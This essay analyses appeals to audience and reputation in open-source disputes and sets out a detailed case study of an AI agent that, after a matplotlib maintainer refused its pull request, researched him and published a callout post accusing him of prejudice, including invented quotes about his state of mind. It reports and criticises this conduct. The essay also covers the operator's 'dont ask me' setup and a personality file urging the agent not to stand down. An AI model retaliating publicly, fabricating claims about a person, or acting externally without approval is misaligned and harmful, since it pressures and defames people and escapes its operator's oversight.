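# Appeals to audience and reputation in open-source disputes

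## Who decides in an open-source project, and who can be appealed to

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, change and pass on its code. The Linux kernel and the Python language are open source, as are many thousands of small libraries that other programs use for tasks such as drawing a chart or reading a date. The licence lets people change their own copies, but it doesn't give them a right to change the copy that everyone else downloads. A few people, often volunteers, control that copy. When they turn down a change, the person who wrote it sometimes takes the argument to a more senior member of the project, its users or strangers on social media. Widening a dispute means bringing in people who were not part of it, whether or not they belong to the project.

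### A pull request and its refusal

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site where each project has a repository containing its files, their history and the public discussion around them. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, which is a thread for reporting a bug or asking for a feature. To offer code, a contributor edits a personal copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for maintainers to review and merge into the shared copy. Maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse changes to a project or part of it. On GitHub they exercise that authority through merge rights, which only accounts with write access to the repository have.

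Suppose a contributor to a date-reading library writes a faster parser. She opens a pull request with a benchmark, and the project's automated tests pass. A maintainer reviews the change and points out that it drops a date format some users still need, so she restores it. Two weeks later he closes the pull request, explaining that the gain in speed does not justify extra code that he would have to maintain for years. Her code may have been fine, but a maintainer can refuse a change because of the upkeep, since a contributor can leave after the merge more easily than a maintainer can.

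The closed pull request stays publicly visible, and people can keep commenting on it. If the contributor types @ followed by someone's username (an @mention), GitHub by default notifies that person and subscribes them to the thread, though they don't have to answer. A review request is more formal and lists a named person as a reviewer on the pull request, but outside contributors usually can't make one, so she mostly has to rely on @mentions. The maintainer can lock the thread so that only people with write access can comment, but in a public repository everyone else can still read it and link to it from other sites.

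Whether anyone can reverse a maintainer's decision depends on the project. The governing body is whoever can overrule a single maintainer. For Linux that is the founder, Linus Torvalds. Python has an elected steering council, Debian has a technical committee, and Rust had a core team in 2021. A small library may have no governing body, because the maintainer who closed the pull request is also the founder and the only person with merge rights. Where a governing body exists, the written procedures for appealing to it vary considerably.

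Many projects also have a code of conduct, a set of rules about behaviour that usually names the people who receive complaints. Our contributor could use it to report an insult. She could not use it to report a preference for simpler parsers. That gives a disappointed contributor some reason to describe a technical refusal as mistreatment, if the conduct complaint is the only one that somebody has to answer. (Sometimes, of course, it was mistreatment.)

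Her last resort is to fork the project, which means copying the whole code base, giving it a new name and developing it separately. LibreOffice began this way in 2010, as a fork of the office suite OpenOffice.org. GitHub also uses "fork" for the personal copy that a contributor makes before opening a pull request, which doesn't imply a dispute.

### Four ways of bringing people in

The mildest move is to tag a senior maintainer in the thread. This is an internal appeal, a request for someone with authority in the project to review a decision. It reaches one person or a handful, who can decide the matter if they have authority over the disputed code and can otherwise only advise. The appeal is still partly public, because the first maintainer now has to defend the decision to a colleague while everyone else reads.

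A reputation appeal is the argument that a decision or a person will damage how the project is seen. The contributor can make it in the same thread, so the people it reaches directly may be the same maintainers as before. But the maintainers now have to imagine an audience of users who may switch to another library, companies that may withdraw support, and newcomers who may never join. These people cannot merge anything, but they can leave or stay away, and the appeal depends on how much the maintainers would mind.

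Cross-posting to social media replaces the imagined audience with a real one. The contributor links to the thread from a social network or a discussion site such as Reddit, and readers follow the link. Some of them use the library and can stop using it. A few may know more about date formats than anyone in the original discussion and can give useful advice. Most have no stake in the project and can do little except approve or shame. When many outsiders criticise one person at once, it is a pile-on, whether or not anyone organised it. People call it brigading when they say someone directed it.

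A callout post is a public text that names a person and accuses them of misconduct. In February 2026 an AI agent (a language model with tools and accounts that can act without approval for each step) published one about a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib who had closed its pull request. Anyone who later searches for the person's name can find such a post, which may include an employer, and readers can shame the person long after the original thread has gone quiet. If the project's governing body reads the post, it also works as an indirect internal appeal, made in front of a public audience.

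### Why the losing side wants company

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the standard account of why losers widen a fight. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, argues that if Harry joins a conflict between Tom and Dick, he changes it "no matter what Harry does". Every later arrival changes it again, because the balance of forces never stays the same when the number of people changes. Whoever is ahead therefore has a reason to keep the fight small, and if it is confined narrowly enough, the outcome is known before it starts. Schattschneider called this the privatization of conflict. Its opposite, the socialization of conflict, begins when people who have lost a private quarrel find the result intolerable and appeal to public authority. He developed the argument in *The Semisovereign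 People* (1960), which opens with a street fight whose onlookers tend to decide who wins.

The pull request thread is about as narrow as a conflict gets. The maintainer has merge rights, so the contributor loses if she can't persuade him. A newcomer may well side with the maintainer, which Schattschneider's reasoning allows. But the maintainer has already refused her patch, so another participant can hardly make things worse for her on this one patch.

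Schattschneider also observed in the address that the most conclusive way to check a conflict is to provide no arena for it. Locking a thread in a project without a governing body comes close to this. He thought that delay helps a conflict grow, since each postponement gives people another occasion for agitation. A pull request that sits open for months can attract onlookers who would never have noticed a prompt refusal.

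Schattschneider also argued that opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever defines it gains power, and that the greatest danger to any conflict is a bigger side conflict that draws the public's attention away. Perhaps a dozen people care how a library parses dates, but far more have an opinion on whether open-source maintainers are rude to beginners. A contributor who wants a crowd is therefore under some pressure to make the dispute about rudeness, and the people who join for that reason may never look at the parsing benchmark.

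Schattschneider presented this as a way of looking at politics that he thought nobody could prove, and he did not claim to have tested it. He also had government in mind, and named ample public power as the greatest prerequisite for making use of conflict. In his account, the losing side appeals to an authority that can impose a result. A one-maintainer project has no such authority, so a contributor who widens the dispute draws in a crowd that has no vote. The crowd can affect the outcome only by changing the maintainer's mind or making his position unpleasant.

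### Complaint and departure

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman distinguished two responses to a firm, organization or state that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can speak up and try to put things right, which he called voice. Loyalty can make them more likely to stay and speak up. His later *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes voice as complaining "while continuing as a member or customer", in the hope of improvement. Tagging a senior maintainer is voice in this sense. A reputation appeal is also voice, but its force comes from the possibility that people will leave, usually people other than the one making the appeal.

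Unlike a firm that loses a customer, a volunteer who gives a library away loses no income when a user switches to another one, and may be glad to have fewer messages to answer. The warning that users will leave should matter more to a maintainer whose employer pays for the work, or who hopes to see the library widely adopted. A fork is more serious because it can take contributors along, but whoever starts one takes on all the upkeep that the maintainer was worried about. Maintainers can also quit, and nobody can order a volunteer back to work, so people who press one too hard may drive them away.

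Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally carried no burden unless loyalty got in the way, whereas voice, or complaint, took time, effort and perhaps money. In 1980 he called that good economic reasoning for normal times, but the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 had reminded him that people can find protest fulfilling in itself. When a dispute reaches social media, a comment takes a minute to write and some people will join in because they enjoy it, so the size of a crowd is poor evidence of how many people the decision harmed.

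### Reasons and leverage

Schattschneider and Hirschman explain why a contributor might seek an audience, but neither settles whether the audience is there to judge the request or to frighten the person refusing it. The political theorist Jon Elster is more useful on that question. His *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a chapter first published in 1995, distinguishes arguing from bargaining as ways of trying to reach agreement. People argue when they try to persuade each other with reasons, and they bargain when they exchange threats and promises. Listeners can judge an argument by its validity, meaning whether it is right, but they judge a threat only by its credibility, meaning whether the speaker will carry it out.

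Elster drew his main cases from the assemblies that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French one of 1791. Some bargaining there used resources from inside the assembly, such as votes to trade. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, an Elster essay also from 1995, covers outside resources as well, including foreign powers, soldiers and "command over crowds". Late in the summer of 1789, three radical French deputies offered a deal to Mounier, the leader of the moderates, who wanted a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. When he refused, as Elster recounts, they threatened to mobilise public opinion against him. Radicals in the assembly also insisted on voting by roll call, which let members and spectators circulate lists in Paris of those who had opposed radical measures. Mounier's side lost on both the second chamber and the veto, and Elster attributes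 much of the defeat to the fear that this publicity produced. Deputies in 1789 had reason to fear for their lives, and a maintainer usually faces something much milder. But in both cases people outside the room learn someone's name, and that person has to consider what they might do.

Leverage is pressure that makes refusing a request worse for the maintainer, whatever the request's merits. One test is whether the pressure would still give him a reason to give way if he were right and knew it. The prospect of a hundred angry strangers would, unlike a benchmark.

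An argument does not become leverage just because the person making it has selfish motives. Our contributor may want her name in the project's history while talking only about what users need, but her point about users is as good or bad as it would be from anyone else. Elster thought that public debate pushes people to present their own interests as the common good, and that this tends to produce fairer decisions because the powerful can't press their full advantage while claiming to serve everybody. He admitted that this was speculative. He also thought that public debate encourages stubbornness and grandstanding, whereas the American delegates, meeting in private, could change their minds. A pull request thread is public from the first comment, so a maintainer who has said no there may find it harder to say yes later, and drawing a larger audience to the dispute could make the maintainer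 less willing to reconsider.

Threats and warnings can be hard to tell apart. In Elster's usage, a threat is about what the speaker will do, and a warning is about what will happen whatever the speaker does. A union leader who says he won't be able to stop his members from striking has issued a warning, at least formally. Managers may suspect that he has more control than he admits, or that he stirred the members up before negotiating. Appeals to reputation have the same ambiguity. "This will make the project look hostile to newcomers" is a factual claim that a sensible maintainer would want to hear if it were true, but it becomes a threat when the speaker is about to write the post that makes it true.

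A callout post published after a maintainer's refusal can work as leverage even if its writer never threatened anyone. Elster noted that a threat which has to be carried out has failed, and that carrying it out cannot undo the event it was supposed to prevent. On GitHub, though, a refusal is often easy to undo, because a maintainer can reopen a closed pull request. Other maintainers who still have refusals of their own to make also read the post.

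One message can contain both kinds of appeal. The contributor might write under her closed pull request: "The parser is 30 per cent faster on your own benchmark and every test passes. I'd rather settle this here than write about how you treat outside contributors." The maintainer can check the claim about speed, and if it is correct, it is a reason to merge no matter who makes it. The second sentence would put the same pressure on him even if the parser were slower. He also cannot easily answer one without answering the other. If he reopens the pull request, onlookers may conclude that he gave in, and if he leaves it closed, she can post that he ignored the benchmark. She could also soften the ending to "people are starting to notice how you treat outside contributors". That is phrased as a warning, and whether it is honest depends on who those people are and how they came to notice.

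## Matplotlib, February 2026: an AI agent's post about the maintainer who refused its code

Matplotlib is Python's best-known charting library, and volunteers maintain it. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, opened issue 31130 to report that part of the code ran more slowly than it had to. He described and benchmarked a solution, then left the change for someone else to make. The issue carried the label "Good first issue", which marks an easy task for people new to a project. An AI agent took it up and, when Shambaugh refused its code, published a post attacking him by name. Shambaugh gave his side in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and the agent logged its steps on its website, so readers can check much of what happened.

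### The pull request thread

The task was to replace one function of NumPy, the array library that matplotlib builds on, with a faster equivalent. Suppose a chart has x-values 1, 2, 3 and y-values 4, 5, 6. The original function, column_stack, writes each point to memory as a pair, giving 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. The faster method, vstack followed by a transpose, copies each list whole, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and then returns a view that reads that memory in pairs.

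Pull request 31132 came from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun. The account's website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and have it work across the internet with little oversight. In *First Open Source Contribution*, a post dated 10 February, Rathbun (2026) described writing a script to replace all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files with vstack. The project's automated tests failed almost immediately, because the two methods aren't always interchangeable. For example, column_stack can add a plain list of 19 numbers to a table with 19 rows and 3 columns as a fourth column, but vstack stops with an error. The agent cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. It planned to wait for a review and then look for more good first issues "to build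 experience".

Shambaugh closed the pull request with a single comment. He wrote that the contributor's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that, according to the discussion in 31130, "this issue is intended for human contributors".

In *Two Hours of War*, a post dated 11 February, Rathbun (2026) logged its response under the heading "Counterattack". The agent wrote "Research the target" above commands that queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and everything he had submitted to matplotlib. It then wrote a callout post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its own site and linked to it from the closed pull request. The first link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. The agent said it went from submitting its code to a "full-on public battle" in two hours, but this seems inconsistent with its post dated the day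 before, in which the pull request was already open.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the comment in a blog post with the same title as Shambaugh's. The agent addressed Shambaugh by username, announced a detailed response to his "gatekeeping behavior", linked to it and finished: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

Jody Klymak, another of the project's core members, replied, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world" (quoted in Fuqua, *agentic smack down*). Tim Hoffmann, also a maintainer, took the complaint more seriously. He explained that the project leaves easy issues open on purpose so that newcomers can learn to work with it. He added that agents can now produce code with little effort, while humans still have to review it by hand.

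Shambaugh then wrote the agent a long reply. He said that speed was one consideration alongside trust, communication, the burden of reviewing and the health of the community, and that closing the pull request had followed policy. He called a public accusation of prejudice "a wholly inappropriate response" to a closed pull request. The accusation would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off because the situation was new and he wanted to see how it developed. Nobody in the thread knew whether a human had told the agent to write the post.

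The agent backed down. As Mossdorf, in *WTF*, reported for the German technology site heise, it published a second post a day later under the title "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". There it admitted that it had "crossed a line", undertook to apologise in the pull request and promised to read project guidelines more carefully and to keep its responses to the work and not the people. The thread had grown to 45 comments by the count of Edwards and Orland, in *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, before a maintainer locked it. (Ars Technica later took that report down, because it attributed to Shambaugh's blog quotations that an AI had fabricated.)

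### Checking the callout post

The agent's first complaint was that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because of who submitted it, without faulting the code. His closing comment supports this, since it contains no technical review. The agent also claimed that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", but his comment concerned only one issue, which the project had set aside for people. The claim roughly matched matplotlib's broader policy, though the agent was wrong to present that policy as one man's decision. Shambaugh writes that the project requires a human in the loop for any new code, someone who can demonstrate an understanding of the change.

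The agent wrote that its pull request was closed "not because it broke anything". That is true of Shambaugh's reason, and the final version did pass the tests. But a reader would probably assume that the code had never broken anything, and the agent had explained in a post on the same website, dated a day earlier, how its first version broke the build. A smaller error was that the description of the pull request listed three modified files, when a forum commenter called nimble pointed out that the change touched four.

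Rathbun based most of its case for hypocrisy on Shambaugh's contribution history. It counted at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had merged, and compared one of them, a 25 per cent gain, with its own 36 per cent. Anyone can look up such a record on GitHub, and nothing suggests that the agent made it up, but its inference that Shambaugh was guarding his territory is much weaker. In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had discovered the optimisation Rathbun submitted, and that he spent more time writing up and benchmarking the issue than he would have needed to make the change. If he had wanted credit for another performance improvement, he could have made the change himself, and someone protecting his territory wouldn't usually prepare that work for strangers.

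The agent had no evidence about Shambaugh's feelings. A machine might threaten an expert in a way that human beginners don't, but that is a theory about how he felt. The agent introduced this part of the post with "Here's what I think actually happened", then dropped the hedge and wrote that the pull request "threatened him". It also put a question in quotation marks, as if Shambaugh had asked himself what his value was if an AI could do this. He had written nothing of the kind. The agent then treated the question it had invented as proof, writing "It's insecurity, plain and simple."

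The agent also claimed that Shambaugh had hidden other bots' comments on the issue. The issue's history would show whether he did, but hiding them would be little evidence of insecurity. Matplotlib had asked people not to post language model output as comments, so he would have been enforcing that rule. Shambaugh says the agent also presented hallucinated details as truth and searched the wider internet for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was "better than this".

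The post mixed an accurate account of the refusal and real data about Shambaugh's work with an invented account of his state of mind. The accurate parts lend the invented part some credibility. A reader who follows the links will find that he did close the pull request without a review and that he does write performance improvements, but may not notice that neither fact is evidence of fear.

In the thread, the agent also wrote "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib," taking the prejudice for granted and moving on to its consequences for the project. Without the faster function, users lost only a few microseconds per call, so the accusation has force only if matplotlib stands to lose something larger, such as its good name among potential users or contributors. That makes it a reputation appeal, aimed at a volunteer who presumably cares about the project. In Elster's terms it is phrased as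 a warning, but the agent had just published the post that could cause the damage and had linked to it directly above.

In the post, the agent asked the public whether "we" were going to let gatekeepers like Shambaugh decide who gets to contribute. This moved the dispute from stacking arrays to AI and discrimination, the kind of bigger side conflict that Schattschneider described.

The post was a way to pressure Shambaugh, since it would have been just as unpleasant for him if the benchmark had been worthless. Rathbun was fairly open about this in the log, where its lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and the value of "permanent documentation of bad behavior". Shambaugh connects the case to blackmail. That word seems too strong to me, because Rathbun never offered to hold the post back in exchange for a merge. It published first, and a merge afterwards would not have removed Shambaugh's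 name from the title.

### The 36 per cent

The agent's figure came from Shambaugh. He had benchmarked the two methods for issue 31130, and nimble noticed that the agent had copied the results into its pull request. Shambaugh had tested two cases, one of which involved broadcasting, NumPy's way of stretching a smaller array to match a larger one.

| Case | column_stack | vstack and transpose | Less time | Faster |
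|---|---|---|---|---|
| With broadcasting | 36.47 µs | 27.67 µs | 24% | 32% |
| Without broadcasting | 20.63 µs | 13.18 µs | 36% | 57% |

In the second case the time per call falls from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a reduction of 36 per cent. The computer can therefore do about 57 per cent more work in the same time, which is the speed-up. The agent called the 36 per cent a speed-up and so understated the improvement. It also based its public complaint on the better of the two results.

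Comparing this 36 per cent with Shambaugh's 25 per cent is of very little use, whichever way one calculates it. A percentage applies only to the operation someone timed, and the benefit to users depends on how much of their waiting time that operation takes up. A thousand calls to the new method would save about seven and a half milliseconds. A smaller percentage reduction in a slow step could easily save users more time.

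The maintainers kept discussing the optimisation after the closure and decided against it. Shambaugh reports that they found the improvement "too fragile / machine-specific" to be worth the effort, and that the code wouldn't have been merged anyway. The agent had argued that "performance is performance", whoever wrote the code, but the gain apparently varied from one computer to another.

One commenter under Shambaugh's post thought this weakened his case. If the change wasn't worth having, the commenter argued, a human beginner would have wasted an afternoon on it too, and refusing it on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another commenter answered that a human can still learn from the feedback on a rejected patch. I think the first objection is partly right. The maintainers reached their technical verdict only after the closure, so it can't have been the reason for the refusal,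 which has to be justified by the policy. But the verdict does mean that matplotlib lost nothing by refusing the change.

Doubtful speed-ups seem to be common among agents' contributions. For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 71,677 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Using a text filter, then language models and then their own reading, they found 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. They then took 30 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement, and tried to run the same workload on the code before and after each change. They succeeded for 23 fixes, and the claimed improvement held in six of those.

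Six out of 23 is a poor result, but the test was rough, and Qi and colleagues call it a pilot. It used three runs per fix, mostly on workloads that agents had built, and a workload that misses the slow part of a program can hide a real improvement. They also re-ran 30 merged fixes, choosing ones that changed a test. Eighteen met their criterion for delivering the claimed gain, three gained less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The two groups of fixes were selected differently, so comparing 18 out of 30 with six out of 23 doesn't show that maintainers pick well.

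For a maintainer judging a new pull request, the result for merged fixes may be the more worrying one. Nearly a third of those fixes brought no significant gain or did harm, even though maintainers had accepted them. Performance is hard to measure, even for careful people. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order in which a program's parts were linked, or the size of its environment variables, changed running times enough to turn an apparent gain into a loss. The matplotlib patch was in a better position than most because its benchmark came from a maintainer, not from the agent that submitted it, but the gain still turned out to be fragile.

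### Judging the code or the coder

There is a better defence of the agent's slogan than the one the agent gave. Users of matplotlib get the same chart at the same speed whoever wrote the code. Rejecting a correct patch because of its author makes the software slightly worse for everyone, and a project that does so regularly will lose good work without noticing. Rules about authors also give people a reason to hide who or what wrote the code. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent because its website said so, and a person who had pasted in the same code under a human name might well have received a review. On this view, maintainers who worry about bad patches should judge each patch on its quality.

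Maintainers do seem to judge the coder. Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for performance fixes rose from about a third to 70 per cent as the agent's track record in the repository improved. It also rose from 33 to 84 per cent with the share of other agents' work, or the same agent's other work, that the repository had already merged. Tests and benchmarks in the pull request made no detectable difference. These are associations, and agents with good records may write better patches in ways the researchers did not capture. But the findings give some support to the complaint that evidence about the code counts for less than it should.

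They also suggest why a maintainer would behave like this. Checking a performance claim properly takes repeated runs under controlled conditions, and nobody can do that for every stranger. Looking at a contributor's earlier work is a substitute that takes less effort. The agent had no such record at matplotlib because this was its first pull request there.

The maintainers had several reasons for wanting a human involved, and some apply more broadly than others. Hoffmann's point about the work of reviewing applies to any code an agent produces. Even with only nine replacements in four files, somebody has to check each one, because each depends on the shapes of the arrays, as the agent's own failed attempt showed. A human who understands the change does some of that work before the maintainer sees it and can answer questions afterwards.

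The teaching purpose is the most convincing reason for this closure. The maintainers could have made the change themselves in less time than Shambaugh spent preparing issue 31130, so the code was not their main aim. They wanted a beginner to go through the process and perhaps come back. If an agent completes the task, no beginner can learn from it. "Judge the code" is the wrong standard for an exercise, because correct code doesn't show that a beginner has learned how to contribute.

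The agent might itself have counted as a beginner, since it had listed what it learned about NumPy and wanted more good first issues for practice. Shambaugh thinks the effort of teaching is wasted on "ephemeral AI agents". That may be slightly hasty, since he also describes how an OpenClaw agent can rewrite the file that defines its personality, and lessons might survive in such files. Even so, matplotlib would benefit only if whoever ran the agent kept it working on matplotlib, and the project had no way of knowing who that was. This argument applies only to issues reserved for learners and wouldn't justify refusing an agent's fix for a serious bug.

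Another reason Shambaugh gave in the thread was that Matplotlib exists to show data to people, so many maintenance tasks need a person to look at the result. He conceded that many other tasks don't affect what appears on the screen, and this optimisation, if it worked as intended, was one of them.

### The written rule and the way to contest it

Shambaugh told the agent that the project's public guidelines or the comments on the issue would have led it to the policy. The comments were the better source, because Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* did not mention autonomous agents. An early version of the guide advised people to "be wary" of posting a language model's output as comments, and by November 2025 Matplotlib had changed this to an instruction not to do it. People who used AI to help write code had to understand the changes fully and be able to explain why they were correct. This requirement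 assumes that a person is involved, which fits Shambaugh's description of a human in the loop. The guide also described good first issues as suited to new contributors, but it did not close them to AI.

By 23 February, within two weeks of the dispute, matplotlib's policy made it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents. Golin (2026) copied that text when he proposed that day that NuttX, another open-source project, adopt the policy. It is unclear whether matplotlib added the ban before pull request 31132 or because of it. If it came afterwards, the agent could fairly complain that it had not been given notice, though the complaint would be minor because the discussion under the issue had already reserved the task for humans.

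Matplotlib's rule has since become stricter and clearer. As of June 2026, its *Contributing guide* treats any direct interaction by external bots or agents as unacceptable, including opening issues and commenting, and warns that the project will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues. Its pull request form now has a section for disclosing AI use. NumPy takes a similar position on responsibility. Its *AI Policy* requires contributors to be able to explain the code they submit and forbids them from having AI generate their pull request descriptions automatically.

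A contributor who disagreed with a refusal in February had several ways to question it. The obvious one, which Shambaugh mentioned in his reply, was to leave a comment asking for an explanation. The November guide also pointed newcomers to a public forum, a private chat room with core developers and a monthly meeting that anyone could attend. None of these was a formal appeal, but each would have reached people with authority in the project. As of June 2026, Matplotlib's *Community management guide* lets people appeal a ban through a code of conduct report but has no equivalent for refused code.

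The agent used none of these routes before it published. In its log, the second item on a list of next steps was "Consider appealing to matplotlib maintainers if the gatekeeping continues", after watching whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down". It planned to consider an internal appeal only if the public attack failed.

It is harder to say how far the internal route was open to an agent. Read strictly, the rule against posting model output as comments would have prohibited even a polite request for reasons. Shambaugh evidently didn't read it that way, since he recommended such a request, but he also asked agents to stop lobbying the project about its AI policy. A contributor who may not argue against the rule that excludes it has some grounds for complaint. The person who ran the agent was free to join the forum or the monthly meeting and argue that matplotlib should accept agents'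 code. That is the only route left under the June 2026 rule, which bars agents from commenting at all.

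## Who was behind the matplotlib post, and what it achieved

Six days after the callout post, an anonymous person who claimed to run the agent, MJ Rathbun, published a statement on its website. Shambaugh reproduced much of it in a follow-up post, along with the file that set the agent's personality. The statement is the only account from the operator, the person who configured and ran the agent, and it warrants some suspicion.

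### The operator's account

The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and told it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests, and set its own reminders to check for mentions and respond to issues. They also told it to blog often so that they could follow its progress without getting messages from it, and it later published the attack on Shambaugh on this blog.

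By this account, the operator guided the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on a pull request, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Between those two denials, they wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is a confession if taken literally. They probably meant "did not", since the surrounding text describes someone barely involved, and Shambaugh treats the line as a denial.

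Even if all of this is true, the operator bears some responsibility. Telling an agent not to ask means approving its replies in advance. The operator says that when the agent reported the hostile reactions to its post, they replied only "you should act more professional". They didn't explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the post.

The agent read its personality file, SOUL.md, at the start of each session and could rewrite it. OpenClaw's default version, as Shambaugh quoted it, began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." In MJ Rathbun's version, the second sentence had become "You're important", and the next described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Later instructions were to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The passage closest to what happened was headed "Don't stand down" and continued, "Don't let humans or AI bully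 or intimidate you."

Someone may also have deleted two cautions from the agent's instructions. A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's default file includes instructions to be careful with "anything public" and, when in doubt, to "ask before acting externally". Neither appears in the file the operator released. The default may have been different in February, so the operator's copy may never have included them. But they cover actions like publishing a post that accuses a named person of prejudice, and "dont ask me" is close to the opposite of the second.

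The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and its "only real rule" started with "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked, with no sign of a jailbreak (a trick to get a model past its safety training). The file did include an instruction to push back, which the agent may have followed because it took a closed pull request for bullying. That explanation is plausible, but this is one incident, and testing it would mean putting agents with and without the instruction through the same refusal many times. The testers would also have to guess which model to use, because the operator switched between several from different companies.

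### How likely it is that the agent acted alone

Shambaugh used GitHub data to reconstruct the account's activity. It was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the callout post appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account. The pattern is much weaker evidence of whose idea the post was, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in those eight hours.

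After the operator came forward, Shambaugh published an estimate that there was a 75 per cent chance that the agent had written the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He put the chance that the operator had ordered the attack, or had seen it happening and approved it, at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human had posed as an agent at 5 per cent. For the first scenario, he left open how the agent's personality file became so combative. Misspellings such as "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some of its lines, while others read like a model's prose. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added.

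Most of Shambaugh's evidence counts against the theory that a person was posing as the agent. The agent, Rathbun, researched him and produced posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have, in a style typical of language models. But the evidence would look the same if the operator had given the model a one-line order. The operator's denial and the agent's later conduct count against a deliberate order. Rathbun had planned to document future incidents and "build a case for AI contributor rights", yet it apologised and, according to Shambaugh, attacked nobody else. He thinks a troll would have continued.

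Shambaugh also counts as evidence a comment in which the agent said its operator gave guidance only after the incident. But when he first reported the comment, he called it confused, because the agent also seemed to say it had deployed itself, and he advised against relying on it much. Without it, the gap between 75 and 20 per cent depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person with good reason to play down their part. The odds are a careful guess, and the 20 per cent could easily be too low.

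Others doubted the agent's independence from the start. Willison (2026) reported that readers of Hacker News were sceptical, and agreed that prompting a bot to do such things is trivial. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator's statement, concluded that it was impossible to know whether an agent had acted alone or a human was pretending to be one. It cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where much of the supposedly remarkable machine behaviour had turned out to be the work of people.

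Évelyne, a commenter under Shambaugh's post, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog to be the agent's own work. She suggested that the operator was role-playing as the agent. Someone attached to the character would have felt hurt when a maintainer rejected it for being an AI, and could have retaliated in its name. A commenter on an earlier post argued that the agent had acted on its own. Shambaugh had cited the agent's website when he closed the pull request, the commenter reasoned, so software would naturally try to fix the problem there. Both explanations fit the known facts.

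Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario hardly matters, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the next target, who will read much the same post. The scenario matters more for judging the appeal. If the operator ordered the post, a person used software to try to pressure a maintainer. If not, a person negligently left software unattended with an account and a blog, and nobody decided that Shambaugh deserved this.

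Much of this can't be verified. The operator's statement was posted on the agent's blog, so its author had access to the site, but the agent did too and could have written it. Its spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, which the agent's posts lack, suggest a person wrote it. The agent published a copy of its personality file that matches the operator's except for several missing lines at the end, but this is weak confirmation because the operator controlled the agent. There are no public logs of messages between the operator and the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) files the case under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the post, a qualification that seems about right.

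### What happened to the patch and to Shambaugh

The post did not get the code merged. A polite appeal would probably have failed too, given what the maintainers later concluded about the speed-up. Only the agent's side backed down. If the post affected matplotlib's policy on agents, it presumably made it stricter, since the written rules were tighter afterwards.

The harm to Shambaugh is harder to assess. He calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He knew the author was an agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already taken his personal information off data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He believes the reply has worked "for now", but that the next thousand people targeted won't be ready.

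The Casualty Actuarial Society's profile of him, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, says that he came forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy". Some of that loss of privacy came from answering the attack, since his posts and the press coverage that followed must have made his name known to many people who would never have found the agent's blog. But if he had kept quiet, anyone who searched for him would have found only the agent's version. The target of a callout post has to choose between answering and keeping quiet without knowing how many people would read the accusation if it went unanswered.

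### The public's verdict

Shambaugh wrote a few days after the post that "about a quarter of the comments I've seen across the internet" sided with the agent. He added that this generally happened where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, not where readers had come through his account or the full thread. He concluded that the post had persuaded "large swaths" of commenters.

This is Shambaugh's impression. He didn't say which sites he had read, how many comments he had counted, or what he took as siding with the agent. Someone under attack may remember the hostile comments better, or may mostly see the sympathetic ones that friends pass on. Commenters are also a small and argumentative share of readers, and one person can comment many times. At least one commenter under Shambaugh's own post claimed to be another OpenClaw agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that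 defamed an open-source developer* repeated the figure as a quarter "of the people who commented", which is a larger claim than Shambaugh had made.

His observation about links may be true. People who saw only the agent's post read that a maintainer had refused working code out of insecurity, with nothing about beginners or the burden of review. But a forum whose members already resent open-source maintainers is more likely to link to the agent's blog alone, and some of its members would have sided with the agent whatever they read. To separate the effect of what people read from the effect of what they already thought, someone would have to show the different versions to randomly chosen people.

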